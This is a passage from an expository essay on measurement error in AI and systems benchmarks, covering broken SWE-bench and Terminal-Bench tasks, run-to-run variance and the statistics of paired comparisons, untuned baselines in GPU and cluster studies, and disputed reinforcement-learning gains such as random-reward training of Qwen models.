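The order of the agents changed much less than their scores. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. For *n* agents, this coefficient is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the number of places an agent moved. With 19 agents, 0.958 means the squared moves add up to about 48, so a typical move was between one and two places. Moves that small matter little for telling strong agents from weak ones, but they can change which of two neighbouring agents ranks higher. Neighbours can also have very similar scores. In figures published with version 2.1, the next version of Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.5 scored 79.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 78.4%.

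A high rank correlation is also fairly easy to reach when a test includes both very strong and very weak agents, since repairing a third of the tasks will rarely move a very weak agent above a very strong one. The estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.881 to 0.979. Some of the changes in rank would probably have occurred if the researchers had run the original version twice.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench now number its versions so that users can tell which old results remain valid. If the first number changes, evaluators have to rerun the agents, but if only the second changes, they just have to regrade the saved results.

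### Broken and missing tasks in SWE-bench

Other benchmarks have defects on this scale too. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported material flaws in 59.4% of 138 hard tasks and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and had withdrawn that recommendation by July, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported.

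The second audit appears in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI had those tasks reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five software engineers looked at each task, and that review counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

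Some tests were too strict, and some prompts were misleading or left out requirements that the tests enforced, so a model could fail unfairly. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature, which can raise the score by letting an incomplete fix pass. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Weak tests may explain some of these passes. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the solution during training.

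OpenAI sells models that compete on this benchmark, so it isn't a neutral judge. But a smaller check by Buchanan and colleagues found a similar rate of defective tasks elsewhere. They drew 34 tasks at random from a draft collection based on 29 other benchmarks. AI reviewers flagged 14 of them, and human reviewers confirmed 12 of those, so at least 35% of the sample was defective. The collection was still in development, and converting the tasks to a shared format may have introduced some of the faults.

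Sometimes an evaluator can't run a task at all. Epoch AI, a research group, reported that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. OpenAI (2025) disclosed this in a footnote to the models' announcement.

A reader can calculate the most that such an omission could change a score. A model that scores 70% on 477 tasks has solved about 334 of them. Its score on the full 500 would be 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 71.4% if it solved them all. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* lists the missing tasks and reports that counting them as failures would lower GPT‑4.1's score from 54.6% to 52.1%.

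The real effect is probably much smaller than the worst case. Epoch AI's own tests leave out 16 of the 500 tasks, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* checked one model, GPT-5 Mini, against another group's results for the full set. The model scored 59.9% with the 16 tasks and 59.8% without them. This is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's scores, because OpenAI left out a different set of 23 tasks. The omission matters most in close comparisons between companies. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models, so a two-point lead over an OpenAI model tested on 477 could, in the worst case, come from the missing tasks.

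OpenAI's omission is minor compared with those in the four security papers that dropped SPEC programs without mentioning it. Readers can calculate the limits from the footnote, but they can't do so for a defective task because the published score doesn't show which failures were the grader's mistake.

### Time limits and what they measure

More than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 timed out. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Claude Code, though the harnesses ran different models. These figures exclude attempts that ended in infrastructure failures, about 27% of the original total.

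To see how much the time limits mattered, Buchanan and colleagues gave some agents up to 32 times the standard time. They compared OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and in Terminus-2, a simpler harness that the benchmark's developers provide for all models. GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex under the standard limits, but the gap closed under the longer ones. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

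This is the same kind of causal analysis as in the compiler study. If Terminus-2 scores lower because it is slow, removing the time pressure should remove the gap, and for GPT 5.4 it did. GPT 5.4 still finishes more tasks within the limit in Codex, but it is mostly false that it can solve tasks there that it can't solve in Terminus-2. Readers can easily draw that false conclusion from a leaderboard with a single score per agent. Smaller models such as Qwen 3.5 9B also solved more tasks as the limit rose, but their results levelled off well below those of the stronger models.

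The benchmark's maintainers have argued that a time limit is part of the task. In September 2025 they removed the top entry from an earlier leaderboard because its developer, OpenBlock Labs, had allowed 30 minutes for every task when most had a limit of five. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) compares this to giving one student more time in an exam. OpenBlock Labs ran its agent again with the correct limits and regained first place, so the extra time had not decided the top ranking. The maintainers were still right to insist on the second run, because nobody could have known this without it.

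Speed is also a real ability, since someone whose website is down needs it repaired within minutes. But the task writers for Terminal-Bench 2.0 based the time limits on their own use of time and computing, not on any such deadline, and some limits were too tight even for the reference solution. The clock also runs while the agent waits for the model provider's servers, so the results partly depend on how busy those servers are. The exam comparison works better for version 3.0, because Terminal-Bench now tells agents how long they have.

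The time limit therefore differs from the faults in the tests. If a grader rejects a correct solution, or a memory limit is too low for the reference solution, the resulting failure is purely an artefact and is no evidence about the agent. Epoch AI found another artefact when it tested the open model gpt-oss-120B through several hosting companies. The model has three levels of reasoning effort, but one route to Amazon's service didn't pass on the setting, so the model performed the same at all three. An evaluator using that route would have concluded that more reasoning doesn't help.

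A time limit rewards speed, which users care about, but it is an error to present speed as problem-solving ability. Limits on how much text a model can take in at once raise a similar problem. According to OpenAI, allowing 256,000 tokens raised o4-mini's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified by about 3% and o3's by less than 1%. The same allowance helped o4-mini more, so the gap between the two models depends partly on how much text the evaluator is willing to pay for.

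Whether a setup effect such as link order counts as an error depends on the claim. Anyone who runs the slow build of perlbench does wait longer, so the measurement is correct for that build on that machine. It becomes an artefact when a researcher uses it as evidence about O3. Similarly, a failure caused by a five-minute limit is as irrelevant to a claim about what a model could do if its user were patient as the length of a username is to a claim about O3.

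Terminal-Bench has since moved towards limits that hardly affect the score. Its maintainers ran the tasks with far more time and memory than they needed, then chose settings that would not change the results. Version 4.0 gives every task eight hours, a limit that the leading models rarely or never reach, according to Terminal-Bench. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, a difference in efficiency that a pass rate alone does not show.

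## Coding agents that score differently each time they are run

AI agents' scores change from run to run even when the setup stays the same. Averaging more runs reduces this random variation, because scores that are too high and scores that are too low tend to cancel out. It does not remove the kind of measurement bias that Mytkowicz and colleagues found, which stays the same from run to run.

### Java programs and the best of thirty runs

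Systems researchers had the same problem when benchmarking Java programs. A Java program runs on a virtual machine, which compiles the busiest parts while the program runs. Small shifts in timing change which parts it optimises and when it clears unused memory, so the running time varies from run to run.

*Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation* (Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout, 2007) surveyed 50 papers on Java performance. Sixteen did not explain how they measured performance. Ten reported the best of several runs, and eight reported the average. Only four of the 50 gave confidence intervals, which show how far an average might be from the true value.

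The researchers then tested these shortcuts by comparing five methods of clearing memory, two at a time, on 14 programs. They checked the results against their own method, which used 30 runs and 95% confidence intervals. For start-up speed, the common shortcuts gave misleading results in up to 16% of comparisons, meaning that they showed a winner when the gap could have been chance. Some shortcuts showed the wrong winner in more than 3% of comparisons. For long-running programs, the misleading share rose above 20% when a 1% gap was enough to declare a winner. A "misleading" winner may still be the faster one, since the researchers' method is not a known truth.

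Reporting only the best run was a particularly poor practice. On a database program, one memory-management method looked clearly faster than another because one of its 30 runs was exceptionally good, although the two methods' averages were almost equal. Averages and medians became more accurate with more runs, but the best run did not. Georges and colleagues expected large differences to show up whichever of these measures was used. The choice can mislead when differences are small, and AI developers often advertise leads of two or three percentage points.

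### Ten runs of the same agents

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested each of three models with two harnesses at two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, making 60,000 attempts in total.

The gap between a configuration's lowest and highest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, the Qwen3-32B model in the R2E-Gym harness scored 21.4% in one run and 26.4% in another, so someone who published only one of these runs could have reported either figure. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. It is a better guide to the variation between runs than the gap, which tends to grow as researchers add runs.

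All three models are well behind today's leaders, which may vary less if they solve many of the tasks every time.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

No configuration in the study had scores that varied less at temperature 0 than at its usual setting. Temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens when it picks each next token at random from the model's probabilities. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. The standard deviations at temperature 0 still ran from 1.0 to 1.8 points, and three of the six were above 1.5.

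Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how it splits up the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one gets the higher probability.

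Thinking Machines sent a model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Software that always adds numbers in the same order made all 1,000 responses identical, but in a separate speed test it took 42 seconds instead of 26.

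A difference this small can decide whether an agent completes its task. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a bug in the web framework Django. The text was identical for 93 tokens, and then the wording of the model's plan differed slightly. In one run the agent searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. In the other it searched the whole folder, found the right place and fixed the bug.

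Temperature 0 can also change the ability that evaluators are trying to measure. DeepSWE-preview, another of the models, averaged 31.4% in the simpler harness at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. A perfectly repeatable score would still depend on incidental wording in the prompt, much as perlbench's repeatable time depended on its link order.

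### Two kinds of uncertainty

A score is uncertain partly because the agent might have done better or worse in another run, and partly because the benchmark might have contained other tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, put both into one formula:

variance of the score = (*B* + *W*/*R*)/*N*

*N* is the number of tasks, *R* is the number of runs, and *p* is the agent's chance of solving a given task. *B* is the variance of *p* across tasks, and *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), a quantity that is largest for tasks the agent solves half the time. The standard error is the square root of the score's variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

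For an agent that solves 50% of 500 tasks with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, *B* + *W* is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the standard error of a single run is √(0.25/500), or 2.24 points. The choice of tasks contributes 1.66 points and the choice of run contributes 1.5 (they combine as squares, so 1.66² + 1.5² ≈ 2.24²). Averaging ten runs would cut the run contribution to 0.47 points and the total to 1.73, but no number of runs can bring the total below 1.66.

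Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 short programming problems. About 80% of the problems gave the same result in all five runs, so repetition could remove little variation. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. The models wrote a single answer to each problem in each run, at a low temperature, so agents may behave differently.

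Evaluators who repeat their runs can still miscalculate the confidence interval. Five runs on 99 problems don't give 495 independent results, because a hard problem is hard in every run. Treating the results as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems.

If a claim is only about the tasks in the benchmark, its confidence interval needs to cover only run-to-run variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench for publishing confidence intervals that cover only this variation. The criticism seems right, because readers usually take a benchmark score as evidence about similar tasks too.

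### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose one agent really is 2 points better than another on the same 500 tasks, and both have a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. Evaluators usually want a test at the 5% level, which would find a difference between two equally good agents only 5% of the time. They also want 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of runs needed for each agent is

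*n* = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × *σ*/*Δ*)²

where *σ* is the standard deviation, *Δ* is the difference to detect, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power. Here that gives 2 × (2.8 × 1.5/2)² = 8.8, so nine runs each.

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed, so detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs. The number also depends heavily on the standard deviation. Across the range of standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, detecting a 2-point difference takes between 2 and 13 runs.

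With one run each, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points, so the weaker agent would score higher about one time in six. Averaging nine runs of each agent makes this unlikely on these 500 tasks, but the better agent could still score lower on 500 others.

### Comparing systems task by task

If two students sit different exams, the one with the higher mark may simply have had the easier paper. If they sit the same exam, the same gap is better evidence, and comparing their answers question by question makes full use of it. Miller's formula for agents tested on the same tasks is

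variance of the paired difference = variance of the unpaired difference − 2*C*/*N*

where *C* is the covariance of the two agents' chances of success. It is positive if they tend to find the same tasks hard, which they usually do.

In July 2026, the top two systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, according to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Both had solved 378 tasks and neither had solved 86, so they differed on only 36, of which each had solved 18. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.792 × 0.208/500), or 2.6 percentage points, when calculated from the totals alone, and √36/500, or 1.2 points, when results are paired by task. Without pairing, an evaluator would need about 4.6 times as many tasks to be equally precise.

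The paper applies McNemar's test, which ignores the tasks where both systems got the same result and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than chance would likely produce. If two systems differ on 36 tasks, one must solve at least 25 of them for the pair to pass, which is a lead of 2.8 points. None of the 29 pairs of neighbours in the top thirty passed, and the median gap between neighbours was one task. Failing the test doesn't prove that two systems are equally good. On a larger set of 2,294 tasks, where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs passed.

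Pairing also makes repetition more useful. Wang considers two typical models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. With single runs and no pairing, the difference between their scores has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers that threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing cancels out the difficulty of the problems, so most of the remaining uncertainty is run-to-run variation, which averaging removes. Repetition can therefore make a comparison much more precise even if it barely reduces the uncertainty in one model's score, as Zhou and colleagues found.

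### Errors that remain after many runs and tasks

None of these formulas accounts for error from the choice of setup. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the error from choosing one prompt, one temperature or one AI judge does not shrink as the test gets longer, so ordinary confidence intervals leave it out.

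The choice of harness has the same effect. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how reliable the rankings from 22 agent benchmarks were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of models across harnesses. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a benchmark's model rankings by no more than about 0.1, because too few harnesses had been tried. As with link order, the remedy is to vary the harness and average the results.

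The high figures for fixed pairs are compatible with a leaderboard on which neighbouring systems can't be told apart, because high reliability, like the high rank correlation on Terminal-Bench, is easier to reach when the systems differ widely. On a similar measure, SWE-bench Verified scores 0.994 across all 134 systems on its leaderboard but only 0.475 across the top ten.

### When repeated runs cost too much

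Nine runs cost nine times as much as one, and some evaluations are already very expensive. The 60,000 attempts by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.6 billion tokens in total, not much more than Claude Sonnet 5 used on Terminal-Bench 4.0 alone. They acknowledge the cost, especially for universities, but argue that decisions based on bad information cost more in the long run. That may be true for the field as a whole, but it doesn't help a laboratory that can't pay for the runs. Some groups can pay for repeated runs, and *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports five per task for 21 models on three benchmarks, 138,600 attempts in all.

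A company choosing an agent for one particular job may need even more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the differences between agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, because luck doesn't average out over one task as it does over 500. In one comparison at list prices, a run cost $0.08 with one agent and $1.86 with another on the same model, so 113 runs would cost about $9 with the first and $210 with the second. Three runs were still enough to get a better program, by keeping the best one that followed the rules.

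An evaluator who can afford only one run can still publish an error bar, using the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) with the overall score as *p*. The formula covers both kinds of uncertainty, so cost does not excuse the 80% of security papers that failed to report variation. Publishing the result for each task costs almost nothing and lets others make paired comparisons. Two or three runs on half of the tasks may be enough to estimate roughly how much repetition would help, as they were for Zhou and colleagues.

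A single run of each agent can also support a claim about a large difference between them. If the run-to-run standard deviation is known to be about 1.5 points, a gap of more than 4.2 points on the same tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

A single success can show that a model is able to do something. Wang remarks that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. Failing a task once is much weaker evidence that the model can't do it. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times.

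## Gains measured against untuned comparators: parallel computing and reinforcement learning

A comparison of two systems is misleading if researchers tune only one of them, even if they run each one carefully many times. In parallel computing, this mistake contributed to claims of hundredfold speed-ups. In AI research, the untuned system is often the same model before training.

### Graphics processors against tuned and untuned rivals

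A processor (CPU) has a few powerful cores, while a graphics processor (GPU) has many simpler units that carry out the same operation on different data. Before 2010, researchers moved scientific and financial calculations onto GPUs and reported that the calculations ran 10 to 1,000 times faster than on CPUs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, tested 14 such calculations with code tuned for both chips. The GPU, an Nvidia GTX280, was on average only 2.5 times as fast as the CPU, an Intel Core i7-960.

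The 2.5 figure matches the geometric mean of the 14 published results, whose arithmetic mean is 3.6. The GPU was at most about 15 times faster than the CPU, on a collision-detection program that could use its special graphics circuits. The CPU was faster at sorting and at one physics calculation.

The chips' specifications show how untuned code can produce a much larger ratio. The Core i7 had four cores, each of which could do the same arithmetic on four numbers at once. A program that used one core and handled one number at a time could reach at most a sixteenth of the chip's peak speed. The GPU's peak speed for ordinary arithmetic was 3 times the whole CPU's, but 49 times what such a program could reach.

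An earlier paper had claimed that a GPU simulated fluid flow 114 times as fast as a CPU. Lee and colleagues measured a ratio of 5 after they spread the CPU's work over all its cores and rearranged the data in memory. Both chips then spent most of their time waiting for memory, and the GPU's memory was about 4.4 times as fast. Some of the drop from 114 may come from the choice of chips, since a few studies had compared powerful GPUs with laptop CPUs. Still, the two chips' specifications gave readers good reason to doubt a ratio of 114 without running any tests.

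All twelve authors worked for Intel, which sells CPUs. They chose the chips and the calculations, and they compared Intel's latest processor with a GPU whose successor their paper mentions. They cite five other careful studies that found similarly modest speed-ups, but four of those share an author with their paper. They left out the time needed to copy data to and from the GPU, which favours the GPU, and they acknowledge that this copying can slow real programs considerably. They also published the absolute speed of each calculation on each chip, so Nvidia could have checked the results. The 2.5 figure applies to two particular chips, but the effect of tuning is easier to trust. Using all four cores was enough by itself to make most of the CPU programs 3 to 4 times faster.

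### How many cores it takes to beat one

Researchers who build systems for large computer clusters have often used a different weak baseline, their own system on fewer cores. A program that runs 50 times faster on 100 cores than on one "scales" well, but a wasteful program can scale better than an efficient one.

Suppose a job takes 100 seconds on one core, and 5 of those seconds can't be divided among cores. On 100 cores it takes 5.95 seconds, a speed-up of 17. A second system adds 900 seconds of unnecessary work that divides perfectly, so the job takes 1,000 seconds on one core and 14.95 on 100. Its speed-up is 67, four times the first system's, even though it takes two and a half times as long to finish the job on 100 cores.

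McSherry, Isard and Murray (2015), in *Scalability! But at what COST?*, proposed a measure that this kind of waste can't improve. A system's COST, short for "Configuration that Outperforms a Single Thread", is the hardware it needs to beat a competent program that does one thing at a time on a single core. They wrote such programs, ran them on a high-end laptop, and compared the running times with the times other researchers had published for their clusters.

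One task was to run PageRank, which ranks the members of a network by their links, on a Twitter network of 42 million accounts and 1.5 billion links. The published times for 20 rounds of PageRank on 128 cores were 857 seconds for the system Spark, 419 for GraphX and 249 for GraphLab. The simplest laptop program took 300 seconds when it read the data from disk. A better program took 110 seconds because it kept the data in memory and ordered the links so that the processor could find related items close together.

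Against the better program, Naiad had a COST of 16 cores and GraphLab 512. GraphX's COST was unbounded because it was slower than the laptop in every published configuration.

These figures depend on how much effort goes into the single-threaded program. Putting the links in the better order took 179 seconds, so a user who needed the calculation only once would wait 289 seconds in all, longer than GraphLab's published time. On another task, finding which accounts are connected, GraphLab took 242 seconds on 128 cores. The laptop took 153 seconds with the same algorithm and 15 with a better one. The cluster systems used the slower algorithm because it suited the way they divide up work.

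McSherry and colleagues concede that their comparisons are "neither perfect nor always fair". A cluster may keep working when a machine fails, or handle problems that a laptop can't. The three had also helped to build Naiad, the system with the lowest COST, but they applied the measure to their own work too. One version of a Naiad program had a COST of roughly 100 cores, while another had a COST of 10. A high COST can be reasonable if the system is more reliable, but buyers can't judge that tradeoff if the paper only shows how well the system scales.

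### A rival with its debugging mode on

Researchers can put a competing system at a disadvantage by leaving its default settings unchanged. Heiser describes a published paper that compared a new system with one of his own. The public release of his system had debugging turned on by default, which adds checks that help programmers find faults. Turning it off, as any production user would, makes the system much faster. The paper didn't describe how his system was run, so he suspects, but can't confirm, that debugging stayed on.

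This mistake is easy to miss because default settings seem neutral. A reader who knew the rival's published speed could have spotted a discrepancy, and the rival's developers could have explained it. Heiser therefore advises researchers to list every setting they used for a rival and to contact its developers if the results don't match earlier ones.

### Why training can look more useful than it is

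Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program rewards the correct ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. Researchers then report how much the score rose, using the model before this training as the baseline.

The training also adapts the model to the researchers' own prompt, answer format and length limit. Unless researchers choose settings that suit the untrained model, part of the measured gain comes only from this adaptation. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and concluded that most reported starting scores well below those in official releases or standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly measured.

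They named several settings that could have lowered the starting scores:

- Mathematics tests often require the final answer inside a "box", a LaTeX formatting command. A correct answer outside the box counts as wrong.
- The program that reads the answers may be crude. If it only compares text, it can reject 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2.
- The temperature may differ from the one the developer recommends.
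- The output limit may cut the model off before it reaches its answer.
- The prompt may lack worked examples, which show the model what an answer should look like.

An evaluator can fix all of these causes of inflated gains without training anything. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds two more. Researchers may give the trained and untrained models different resource budgets, and training may teach a model to guess on questions it used to decline to answer.

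### The dispute over random rewards

*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), was the most surprising of the seven papers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its score rose by 29.1 percentage points when they rewarded correct answers, and by 21.4 points when they gave rewards at random, regardless of whether its answers were right.

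Their starting score was 49.4%. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured 64.3% for the same model in a standardised test. The table compares the trained models with both figures.

| What the training rewarded | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Difference from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
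| The model's most common answer | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| Selected wrong answers | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Random answers | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column mixes two test setups. A commenter in a forum discussion of the analysis objected to this because a better setup might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, in which case the original gains would be right. The commenter also found 49% believable because Qwen's developers had reported only 55.4% for the untrained model.

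Chandak and colleagues replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH collection, not the 500 problems in MATH-500, and that two other papers had measured about 64% on MATH-500. They agreed that someone should ideally retest every model in one setup, but said that as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. They mainly argued that a higher score after training doesn't show better reasoning if different settings alone can raise the score. The commenter accepted this and suggested that the papers had given too little evidence for their conclusions.

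That verdict seems right for the published numbers, though a uniform 15-point increase is unlikely. It would raise the model trained on random rewards to about 86% and the one trained on correct answers to about 93%, whereas the fully trained version of the same model that Qwen's developers released scored 82.9% in the standardised test. The gain from random rewards, measured in a good setup, is therefore probably smaller than 21.4 points.

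Shao and colleagues' own tests support the higher starting score. They ran the untrained model with five prompts:

| Prompt | Score on MATH-500 | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| The prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| The prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, another training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
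| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The Latin text raised the score by 19.4 points with no training, nearly as much as random rewards did. Format can't be the whole explanation, because the "Math Problem:" prompt produced fewer readable answers than the default and still scored higher. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team asks whether this is "a feature or a bug" and maintains that the training results hold across prompts. But Chandak and colleagues dispute the size of the gain, which could differ between prompts even if every prompt shows one.

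To settle the question, someone would have to test the untrained and trained models in the same setup, each with the prompt and temperature that suit it best. If the trained model scores about 71%, random rewards add about 6 points. If it scores about 86%, the original figure of 21 points is right. The team's follow-up post links to released models, so outsiders can now run this test without the team's help.

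Shao and colleagues presented the random-reward result as a warning that Qwen's models improve with almost any training signal, and they urged researchers to test new methods on other models too. On the Llama and OLMo families, random rewards did little or lowered the score. Most of the Qwen model's gain from random rewards also disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest held after the models' release.

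### Retesting the trained models in one setup

Hochlehnert and colleagues published their standardised test two months before *Spurious Rewards* appeared. (Prabhu worked on both this test and the analysis of the seven papers.) They first measured how much the setup alone could change the scores of nine models. Changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and changing top_p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens, moved it by up to 8. The same model's score on the 2024 AIME varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters. They put the effect of changing the testing software at 1 to 2 points, but one of the two models tested scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with another.

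Small tests made these comparisons even less reliable. The AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and scores varied widely between runs. At least ten runs are recommended for tests of that size.

They then retested published models on six mathematics benchmarks with the same software and the same type of hardware. They tuned the temperature and similar settings separately for each model and used the prompt format it expected. Each model ran ten times on the small benchmarks and three times on the rest. This approach gives each model comparable care, whereas identical settings could favour whichever model happened to suit them.

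In the retest, most of the claimed gains disappeared for the models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model already trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one. The Open-RS developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. When retested on the 2024 AIME, the starting model scored 28.7% and the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. These differences are well within the run-to-run variation.

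Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only one of these models, DeepScaleR, improved robustly. It scored 37.0% on the 2024 AIME and 30.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with the starting model's 22.3% on the 2025 exam. But their results for another model, FastCuRL, are nearly as good. FastCuRL beat DeepScaleR on three of the six benchmarks and trailed mainly on the 2025 AIME, by 3.3 points, which is one problem.

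The picture was different for models that had not yet learned to answer questions in a helpful format. Training such "base" models produced large gains even in the standardised setup:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 64.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| Trained by SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| Trained by LIMR | 76.5% | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Trained by Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
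| Qwen's own trained version | 82.9% | 15.7% | 10.7% |

The caption of their main results nevertheless says that reinforcement learning brings no "meaningful performance gains". That is too strong, because scores on MATH-500 rose by 12 to 15 points even when the baseline and trained models were both properly tested. Their concern about the AIME is better founded. LIMR gained 10 points on the 2024 problems but lost about a point on the 2025 ones, which suggests that the training helped more with older problems than with new ones.

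They found larger and more consistent gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5% and 26.0% on the two AIME contests, against 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from. But the worked solutions came from larger models, whereas in reinforcement learning of this kind the model only gets feedback on whether its own answers were right. The result is useful to someone choosing a model, but this difference means it isn't a clean comparison of the two training methods.

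### When random rewards help

Random rewards probably have an effect because of a quirk in GRPO, the training method that Shao and colleagues used. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same problem. If the rewards are random, these differences cancel out on average, so they alone should not improve the model. GRPO also "clips" its updates, ignoring any that would raise a token's probability by more than a set fraction, here 20%. A token with a probability of 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%, while a token at 85% can never reach it, because 1.2 × 85% is more than 100%. Clipping therefore favors likely tokens over unlikely ones, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

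Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its responses and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses containing code to as much as 95.6%. When the researchers removed the clipping, the average gain disappeared, though some runs still improved by chance. They also gained 15 points without any training by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

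Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two equally good options. GRPO came to favour whichever option was more likely at the start, while an older method, REINFORCE, did not. The ICML 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* gives clipping as its main explanation.

Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test questions before. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, checked this by giving models the first 60% of MATH-500 questions and asking them to complete the rest. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the missing text exactly in 21.2% of cases, and a Llama model did so in 3.8%. Neither could complete any questions from a set of "Operation" puzzles, which apply newly invented rules. Random rewards still raised both models' scores on those puzzles, which leaked questions can't explain.

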